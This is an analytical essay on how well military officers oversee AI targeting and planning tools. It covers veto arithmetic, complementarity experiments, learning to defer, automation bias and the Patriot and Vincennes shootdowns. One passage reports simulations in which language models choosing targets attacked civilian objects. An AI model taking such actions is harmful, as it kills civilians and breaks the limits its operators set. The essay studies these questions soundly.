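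Ohlund said that future experiments would give participants complex, ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. These would come much closer to the conditions in which defenders of human judgment expect officers to do best. They will also be harder to score, because evaluators can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel but may disagree about whether a commander should risk a tanker crew to save a damaged ship. If the evaluators are senior officers, they may favor plans that resemble their own, so a fair trial would hide from them whether a person or a machine wrote each plan. Some evaluators could also play the enemy, which would show whether a plan that looks sensible survives an opponent trying to defeat it.

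## When overruling the software helps and when it costs accuracy

The Air Force has not published how often staff who could overrule its planning tools ended up with the right answer. That figure depends on three rates. Let a be the share of the software's recommendations that are right, f the share of right recommendations that the person rejects, and c the share of wrong recommendations that the person corrects. A final decision is right if the software was right and the person accepted its advice, or if the software was wrong and the person corrected it. Joint accuracy is therefore

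a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

If officers accepted every recommendation, their accuracy would equal the software's, a. Letting them overrule it improves accuracy only if they correct more wrong recommendations than they reject right ones. If they correct a fraction c of the wrong recommendations and reject a fraction f of the right ones, this means (1 − a)c must be greater than af. The ratio c/f must therefore be greater than a/(1 − a), the number of right recommendations for every wrong one.

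Suppose an officer rejects 5 percent of right recommendations and corrects 60 percent of wrong ones. If the software is 90 percent accurate, 1,000 recommendations include 900 right ones and 100 wrong ones. The officer rejects 45 of the right ones and corrects 60 of the wrong ones, so joint accuracy is 91.5 percent, 1.5 points higher than the software alone. If the software is 97 percent accurate, the same officer has more right recommendations to reject and fewer wrong ones to correct. The officer then rejects 48.5 right recommendations on average and corrects 18 wrong ones, so joint accuracy is 93.95 percent, about three points lower than the software alone.

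| Software's accuracy | Joint accuracy with this officer | Change in right decisions per 1,000 | Highest f at which the officer would break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | +80 | 15% |
| 90% | 91.5% | +15 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 93.25% | −17.5 | 3.2% |
| 97% | 93.95% | −30.5 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 94.65% | −43.5 | 0.6% |

This officer stops improving on the software once it is more than about 92.3 percent accurate. If the software is 97 percent accurate, even an officer who caught every error but still rejected one correct recommendation in twenty would be right only 95.15 percent of the time, less often than the software alone.

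The formula fits yes-or-no questions best, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. If the software proposes a plan, an officer who rejects a bad plan still has to find a good one, so c counts only rejections that lead to a right decision. The formula also leaves out the time checking takes.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of the same condition. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they both gave, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. They also examine seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. In three of the seven, the pair was more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

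Two of these studies show that accuracy depends on accepting the software's right answers as well as correcting its errors. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected about 66 percent of a simulated AI's errors but rejected 20 percent of its right answers, and their final accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 80 percent for the AI alone. Endoscopists diagnosing growths in the bowel corrected only about 42 percent of their tool's errors but rejected fewer than 6 percent of its right answers, and they reached 80 percent accuracy with a tool that was 73 percent accurate. Campagner and colleagues warn of a "dominance trap," in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit that description well, because the radiologists intervened often and lost accuracy by rejecting good advice.

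### When one error is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats a wrongful strike and a refused sound strike as equally bad. Suppose instead that stopping a wrongful strike matters ten times as much as refusing a sound one. With the 97 percent accurate software, the officer stops 18 wrongful strikes in 1,000 decisions, enough to offset 180 refused sound strikes, and refuses only 48.5. The veto is then clearly worth having, although it still lowers accuracy. A thousand decisions can be made in a day, since CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

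If w is the weight on a wrongful strike, the veto is worthwhile when c/f is greater than a/(w(1 − a)). When the software is 97 percent accurate, this officer's veto becomes worthwhile above a weight of about 2.7. With a weight of ten, it remains worthwhile until the software is about 99.2 percent accurate.

The weight of ten is only an example, because choosing a weight is a moral and military judgment that experiments can't settle. With a weight of two, the same veto would do more harm than good. The right weight can also change during an operation. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) uses assumed numbers to simulate a planning cell that weighs military advantage against civilian harm. The cell begins with a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the advantage collapses while the expected harm stays high.

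People may also choose how much weight to give each kind of error for bad reasons. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that favoring one kind of error can be justified when the other does more harm to society, but adds that decision-makers may favor the error their overseers are less likely to notice. In a headquarters, everyone soon hears about a launcher that fired after an officer refused to strike it, whereas a family killed by mistake may never appear in a report. An officer under that pressure might give wrongful strikes less weight than the commander would defend in public.

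The same weight has the opposite effect when the software recommends holding fire. Suppose it dismisses 1,000 vehicles, 97 percent of them correctly, and an officer with the same error rates can order strikes on them anyway. On average, the officer would find 18 missed launchers and wrongly strike 48.5 other vehicles. With a weight of ten, the harm from the wrongful strikes would far outweigh the benefit of finding the launchers. A force that values civilian lives highly therefore has reason to let officers veto strikes freely but to demand more evidence before they add one.

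The greater harm of a wrongful strike, compared with a wrongly refused one, does not by itself show that a person should hold the veto, because engineers can also make the software more cautious. The officer in the example refuses 66.5 strikes in 1,000, and 27 percent of those would have been wrongful. Engineers could instead raise the software's cutoff until it withheld the same number of its least certain recommendations. If more than 27 percent of those were wrong, the higher cutoff would stop more wrongful strikes than the officer does. The case for a human veto is strongest when the software makes wrong recommendations with high confidence, because a higher cutoff would not stop those errors.

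### Why the rates are hard to know

A veto that lowers accuracy overall can still raise it in some places. Suppose the software's 97 percent accuracy is an average over 900 vehicles in open desert, which it labels with 99 percent accuracy, and 100 in towns, which it labels with 79 percent accuracy. If the officer's rates are the same in both places, the veto reduces the number of right decisions by about 39 in the desert and increases it by about 9 in the towns. Using the veto only in the towns would raise overall accuracy to about 97.9 percent. In practice, f and c would probably also differ between the two places.

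A more suspicious officer tends to reject more wrong recommendations but also more right ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general readiness to take advice. It finds that taking more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. An order to "be more skeptical" makes officers less ready to take advice without making them better at judging it, so it could easily lower accuracy in a unit with excellent software.

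Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that better AI weakens people's incentive to stay vigilant, and that some organizations may even prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. If c, the share of wrongful strikes the officer stops, fell from 60 to 30 percent while the software was 97 percent accurate, a wrongful strike would have to count 5.4 times as much as a refused sound one for the veto to break even, up from 2.7 times.

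Armed forces seldom know any of the three rates in war. A strike can destroy the evidence of what its target was, and a vehicle that an officer refused to strike drives away, so nobody learns whether the refusal was right. Even perfect records would contain too few errors for a precise estimate. If an officer caught 18 of 30 known errors, the true value of c could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. Outsiders know even less. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, including its single recommendation.

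### What experiments have found

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Researchers can test for it in experiments because they know the right answers and can score the person, the AI and the pair separately. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in military decision support.

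Each result is given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. This lets researchers compare tasks measured in different units. A value of 0.5 is a medium difference, and a negative value means the pair did worse.

| Comparison in the 2024 analysis | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
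| Pair against the better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| Pair against the better of the two, in choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Pair against the better of the two, in creating content | +0.19, but not clearly different from zero |

On average, therefore, people performed better with AI than without it, but the pairs performed worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used an AI system with 73 percent accuracy in two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's own accuracy. They identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, c/f had to exceed 2.7 in each for overruling it to help, so the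 difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Armed forces have most reason to buy software for tasks where it outperforms their staff, but in the experiments, performance on those tasks usually fell when a human made the final decision. The results varied enormously, however, and many participants were students or online workers without long experience of the task. Most of the scores also counted every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues write that people may be worth including if they prevent rare errors with very serious consequences, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

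Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. For *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find papers and extract the results, and they plan to keep updating it. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the pairs fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20. Newer AI systems thus have not removed the loss found in 2024, although the few experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical.

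In the update, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This supports an idea from the 2024 analysis, which found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The evidence is still weak because the arrangement was not randomly assigned across experiments, so those that divided the work may differ from the rest in many ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful interpretation of the 2024 result. They reexamined its 74 papers and found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and was never told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback. When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human–AI pair tended to outperform the better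 of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. With explanations but no feedback, the pair fell short by 0.31.

None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, officers in training could learn when to overrule their software, but a targeting cell at war seldom gets the feedback it would need to learn this.

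### When the person and the software make the same mistakes

An officer cannot correct a software error that they would have made themselves. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine a person's answer with an AI's, based on how confident each is. They prove, within their model, that no such rule can be more accurate than the better of the two working alone if their errors coincide too often. Their example is two radiologists who trained at the same institution and learned the same habits. An analyst who learned to recognize launchers from the same pictures as the software may be a similarly poor check on it. The exact limit depends on the assumptions of their model, and the result does not cover cases where the person and the AI reach a new answer through discussion.

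People can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst watches a video and is 80 percent sure that it shows a launcher, and the software gives the same figure from the same video. If the two judgments were independent and launchers were as common as other vehicles, the chance that it is a launcher would rise to about 94 percent. If both depend on the same blurred shape, the chance may still be 80 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "correlation neglect" and models its effects.

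In one model, advice from even a weak AI helps if it draws mostly on information the person lacks. When more of their information overlaps, weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the person counts the shared evidence twice, and only a stronger system helps. When the overlap is very high, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with AI advice. If the AI keeps improving while people use it no better, the AI alone eventually does best in every case. Armed forces can reduce the overlap, for example by giving the officer a radio report or a local source that the software cannot see.

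The AI's confidence scores can help people decide when to rely on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all 66 percent accurate but differed in how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more likely to exceed both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's when the scores were more informative. A headquarters choosing between two equally accurate tools should therefore check whether each tool's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

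### Learning to defer

If people are better at some cases and software at others, engineers can train the software to divide the cases between them. In an approach called learning to defer, a model learns both to answer and to recognize which cases it should pass to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the rule that the model passes a case to a person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's own best answer.

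Suppose a model identifies a vehicle under a camouflage net with 70 percent confidence, and the analyst is right about 85 percent of such vehicles. The model should pass that case to the analyst. If it identifies a vehicle under trees with 60 percent confidence, and the analyst is right about only half of those, the model should answer itself. A system that sent every uncertain case to the analyst would send both, and would be less accurate on the second.

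To train a model to decide which cases to pass to an analyst, engineers need examples that each include the picture or report, the true answer and the analyst's answer. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that the analyst may use information the model doesn't have. The model can therefore learn only how often the analyst is right about cases with similar pictures or reports. Engineers can also limit the share of cases the model passes on, so that the analyst has time to review them.

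A targeting cell's ordinary records would be a poor source for this training because they often lack the true answer. If analysts saw the software's label before deciding, the records also lack their independent judgment. Analysts would have to label a large set of verified images without seeing the software's labels. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes research on reducing this burden, including methods that ask only some of the experts about each example or adapt to experts who were absent from the training data.

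Deferral can also account for some errors being worse than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental monitoring, adds up the penalties for a false alarm, a miss, the review itself and the reviewer's mistakes. Its rule can be applied to the launcher by assuming a penalty of 10 for a wrongful strike, a penalty of 1 for a missed launcher, and a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time. If the probability that the target is a launcher is 85 percent, the expected penalty is 1.5 for an automatic strike and 0.85 for automatically holding fire. For a review it is 0.235 plus a penalty for the reviewer's time, so review is probably the best choice. At 99 percent, the expected penalty is 0.10 for an automatic strike and at least 0.109 for a review. Review is then justified only if the reviewer is more than 90 percent accurate on such cases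 or the law requires a person to decide.

An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gives some support to dividing cases in this way. People who checked facts online gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to people, who also saw its prediction. In war, an enemy may try to fool the AI, so a confident prediction would deserve less trust than in fact-checking.

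Most methods for deciding which cases to pass to a person assume that the person's accuracy stays the same, but people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83 percent of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Their method tracks the person's recent results and passes on fewer cases when those results worsen. It outperformed standard methods in tests with simulated experts. However, it requires feedback on whether the person was right, which is available only for cases that it passed on and someone later checked.

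Deferring cases to a person can also change how well that person performs. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that models defer a disproportionate share of rare cases. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Models that deferred a tenth of all cases deferred 38 to 48 percent of the collapsed-lung cases. In the same study, 226 people classified images of galaxies that a model had deferred. People who received mostly one type were less accurate at recognizing that type than people who received a balanced set, perhaps because they doubted that the same answer could be right so often. An analyst who receives one real launcher after another might likewise start to reject some of them.

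*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis assumes the same mix of cases in use as in testing. An enemy can break that assumption by adopting a new disguise, and the model may then stop passing on the cases that analysts now need to see.

Learning to defer, like any arrangement in which the AI decides routine cases, takes the final say away from people in the cases the model handles. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) contrasts it with training people to recognize when an AI system is reliable, which leaves every final decision with them. A force could accept automatic answers when sorting thousands of images, because an analyst can correct a label later. If it used the same arrangement for strikes, no person would have approved the attacks about which the model was most confident.

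## Experiments on following and rejecting AI advice

Automation bias means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, which can lead an officer to follow wrong advice. Algorithm aversion means relying on a system less than its accuracy warrants, which can lead an officer to reject correct advice.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong direction from the system, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an officer who approves a strike on a fuel truck because the software labeled it a launcher makes an error of commission, while an analyst who overlooks a real launcher because the software did not highlight it makes an error of omission. Giving a person the final say helps mainly with errors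 of commission, because in an error of omission there is no recommendation to reject.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to the way people divide their attention. People under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip checking automated advice. Skipping a check can be sensible if the software is nearly always right, so people may not notice when they do it too often.

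Algorithm aversion can also be deadly. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the plane's angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual asks pilots to "remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely.

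### Why reducing one error can increase the other

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* measures people's tendency to agree with advice separately from their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It separates the two because general suspicion makes people reject right advice along with wrong. Participants chose between a plan that an automated system recommended and an alternative.

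Let H be the share of right recommendations that a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. In the standard model, sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose an officer accepts 90 percent of right recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones. Their sensitivity is about 1.8. After a briefing about automation bias, the officer accepts 15 percent of wrong recommendations. If the briefing reduced their overall tendency to accept recommendations but did not change their sensitivity, they would accept about 78 percent of right ones.

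The briefing would have halved the errors of commission but raised the officer's rejection rate for correct advice from 10 to 22 percent. With software that is 97 percent accurate, the officer's final accuracy on yes-or-no questions would fall from about 89 to 78 percent. The officer can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling correct advice from wrong, perhaps through better evidence or training. An experiment that reports a drop in automation bias therefore also needs to report how often participants rejected correct advice.

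### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both errors in future officers. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of airplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to tell.

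Everyone practiced on five airplanes with no time limit and learned whether each answer was right. They then completed ten test rounds, each with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the airplane to identify it, whereas in the harder ones one feature was completely hidden.

After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

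Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using only the easier rounds with AI advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 rounds (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 (9.0 percent). Cadets rejected correct advice in 229 rounds (44.4 percent), and civilians did so in 718 (45.1 percent). The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but about equally prone to algorithm aversion.

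These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The 516 rounds seem to include every easier round in which a cadet had AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. Dividing the 20 errors by the roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice gives about 8 percent, and the same calculation for civilians gives about 18 percent. The researchers also ran a regression on the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI. It predicted similar rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

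| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Percentage of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, approximate | 89% | 90% | Easier rounds with right AI advice, if these were half of the total |

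Cadets and civilians probably do differ in automation bias, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the estimate is based on only 20 errors by cadets. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

### Did participants really reject so much right advice?

The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative, because Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it. A cadet who correctly called an airplane friendly, and then heard from the AI that it was friendly, had no reason to switch. The published totals appear to count that cadet as having rejected right advice, which would explain why the apparent rejection rate is close to 90 percent once the rounds with wrong advice are left out.

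A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, they would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 rounds in which its advice was right. The advice could have corrected them in the other 59, and they switched in about 29. Civilians averaged 52 percent during practice, so on the same assumption the advice could have corrected them in about 382 rounds, and they switched in about 78. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the right advice they needed, and civilians about 80 percent.

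Small changes in these assumptions greatly change the cadets' figure, so it cannot replace an actual count. But the calculation shows that the groups could differ greatly even though their percentages are nearly identical. It also undermines the paper's finding that participants discounted right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, since much of the apparent discounting may have been agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers. A better measure would use only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

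The rounds with wrong advice have a similar problem. If a cadet misidentified an airplane and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one, this was coded as correctly rejecting wrong advice. The cadets' 8.3 percent therefore does not mean that they corrected the other 91.7 percent of the AI's errors.

The advice was also right only half the time. On a question with two possible answers, such advice contains no information, so anyone who can do better than chance should ignore it. Even participants who genuinely rejected correct advice were therefore not relying on the AI less than its accuracy warranted. However, participants did not know how accurate it was, and they had some reason to expect more from an extensively tested teammate.

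Cadets paid attention to the description of testing. Across all the advice they received, they switched their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the teammate had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the teammate was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a thoroughly tested tool is reasonable outside the laboratory, where such a tool is usually better. But in this experiment the well-tested teammate was no more accurate than the other, so favoring its advice could not have improved the cadets' answers.

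### What else could explain the cadets' advantage

The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, whose average practice score of 52 percent was barely above guessing. People who can't identify an airplane have good reason to rely on a teammate's answer. A difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores in the regression, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

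The groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots had become part of student life. Cadets scored higher on every measure of knowledge and experience of AI, and Kahn and colleagues accept that some of this reflects the later date. They defend the comparison by arguing that the airplane task does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. This defense is less convincing for university students, who have been among the keenest users of chatbots. In the regression, however, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

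The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the experiment did not vary education. A direct test would assign some cadets to take a course on AI before the task and others to take it afterward. Nationality or selection could also explain the difference, because the cadets attended an American academy with competitive admission and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

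Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for officers. They have military training, but most have never run a targeting cell or used a tool for months and seen it succeed nearly every time. Such experience matters because an earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The stakes were also low, since cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points for finishing the survey, whatever their answers. The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

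### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

The civilians came from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), that gave the same airplane task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

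Willingness to switch after AI advice followed roughly that curve. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The index of background, which runs from 0 to 1, combined factual knowledge, familiarity with the topic and experience of using AI or writing code. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so the estimate for those with the most background rests on relatively few people.

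Switching is not the same as automation bias, because the advice was right half the time and a person who switched might have corrected a mistake or made one. The curve shows that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most willing to take advice, but it does not show that they took too much. Horowitz and Kahn also found more switching in the harder rounds and less among people who had done well in practice, as one would expect of sensible people who look for help when they are unsure.

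Respondents switched most often on the advice of a human analyst with extensive testing and training. But when the teammate was still undergoing testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Headquarters staff might therefore trust an unfinished AI tool more than a trainee, even if the tool comes with a warning label.

### When distrust does not prevent the error

An officer may recognize that a tool is poor and still do worse because of it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022), 247 online participants tried to earn the most revenue by assigning delivery trucks to regions. On each of four maps, a different software "bot" proposed a plan worth 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent of the best possible total. Participants could check the plan against the figures and revise it, with no time limit.

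Participants trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one and could broadly rank the bots by quality. Yet their plans were significantly worse with any of the three flawed bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which a starting figure or plan biases later judgments toward it even when people know it is unreliable. A planner who begins with a flawed route may fix the obvious mistakes without asking whether the trucks should go that way.

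Because every map came with a proposal, the experiment does not show whether people would have planned better alone. Someone who starts with a perfect plan only has to leave it unchanged, so some drop in performance with a worse plan is unsurprising. The bot's quality no longer predicted participants' results on the last two maps, perhaps because participants had come to rely less on its proposals. Surprisingly, people who reported more familiarity with algorithms or route planning trusted the bots more and performed worse, so self-reported expertise may not protect against bad advice.

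A later study by Frame and others, *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024), examined the benefits of such aids for planning intelligence-gathering routes. In one experiment, participants saw two possible routes at once and chose the best overall plan. Those who used the aid were more likely to adopt simple decision strategies, which led to better routes. In another experiment, participants chose two routes one after the other, and the aid directly improved their choices and made the work feel easier. The two studies are compatible, since good proposals save effort even though bad ones are hard to reject.

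### Soldiers deciding on strikes

The experiments closest to real targeting found more aversion to AI advice than bias toward it. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments, making combat decisions with a detailed replica of a decision support system for military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

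Greater possible harm justifies demanding more certainty from any adviser, so people who refuse more strikes when more civilians would die are not necessarily averse to AI. A better test of aversion is to compare how people respond when an AI and a human analyst recommend the same strike. A reader who commented on Schneier's post says both experiments made this comparison, and that the preference for human analysts shrank when participants could see more of the data behind the AI's advice.

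Even preferring an analyst's advice to an AI's would be a mistake only if the AI deserved as much trust. Soldiers may reasonably believe that an analyst would notice a school bus that the software had no category for. And if explanations make people accept more recommendations, researchers need to know how many of the additional recommendations are wrong, because the explanations might only replace aversion to AI with automation bias.

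The West Point cadets identified airplanes in a survey, where a mistake harmed nobody even hypothetically, while the Israeli personnel decided on attacks that would kill people in the scenario. The prospect of killing civilians may have made the Israeli personnel more careful with a machine's advice than the cadets had reason to be. Participants in any such study also know that researchers will examine their choices, and they are not under fire when they decide. The Israeli study is still better evidence about behavior than surveys of officers' opinions, such as Lushenko's, because its participants had to act on particular recommendations.

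### Advice from language models

The airplane experiments used a one-line verdict, such as a statement that the AI had identified the aircraft as friendly. A large language model can add several paragraphs of reasoning, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make such advice seem more credible. An officer would find it easier to question a one-line verdict than a well-written case for a strike that cites terrain, enemy habits and the commander's intent, even if both came from the same misread image.

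Research on language models in military decisions has often tested the models instead of the people they would advise. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for the countries and chose the targets. All three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, attacked civilian objects in some simulations. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Drinkall did not test versions adapted for military use.

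These results suggest that the choice of model can greatly affect how much bad advice an officer receives, but they don't show how much of it the officer would reject. No published experiment appears to have measured how often serving officers follow a language model's wrong advice on targeting and reject its right advice. Such an experiment would need recommendations known to be right or wrong, a realistic level of accuracy, and a comparison group without the model.

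### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode. The semi-automatic mode is closer to decision support, because the system identifies and ranks threats for a person to engage. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in this mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft, which is an error of commission.

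The Army had encouraged that error. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile, and critics found that its training relied on rote drills instead of judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also gave crews reason to trust it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita therefore treat the case as automation bias built into an organization rather than a flaw in one operator's thinking.

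Aircraft far outnumbered missiles over Iraq, which also made caution more valuable than the Army's planning had assumed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriot might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft flights. If Patriot and its crews had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a threat, they would have had about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time, even though the system would have classified nearly every aircraft correctly.

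After the Tornado shootdown, the Army introduced safety measures to put people more firmly in charge, but a Patriot battery then shot down the F-18, according to Breaking Defense. The article quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system." A crew that cannot judge the system's output has no good basis for rejecting it.

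Operator bias only partly explains the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses them as a case study of how flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents. In an earlier Patriot failure that Ding describes, the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running for too long, a fault that more skepticism from operators would not have corrected. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

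### The USS Vincennes

The Vincennes disaster of 1988 is the usual counterexample, because the crew made a fatal mistake although the system's data were right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

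The CSET report contrasts the Navy's preference for human decisions with the Army's preference for automatic operation. Its evidence includes a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns sailors that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft may malfunction and says they must assume a contact is an enemy if it does not respond correctly and time is short. The manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can illustrate the Navy's general outlook but cannot have influenced the crew.

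"Aegis worked correctly" is also a narrow standard, because a computer can record the right altitude and still be of little help if the crew can't take it in during a battle. Ding lists the Vincennes among the accidents that flawed software development contributed to. The ship's large display screens did not show an aircraft's altitude, so sailors had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the airliner was climbing.

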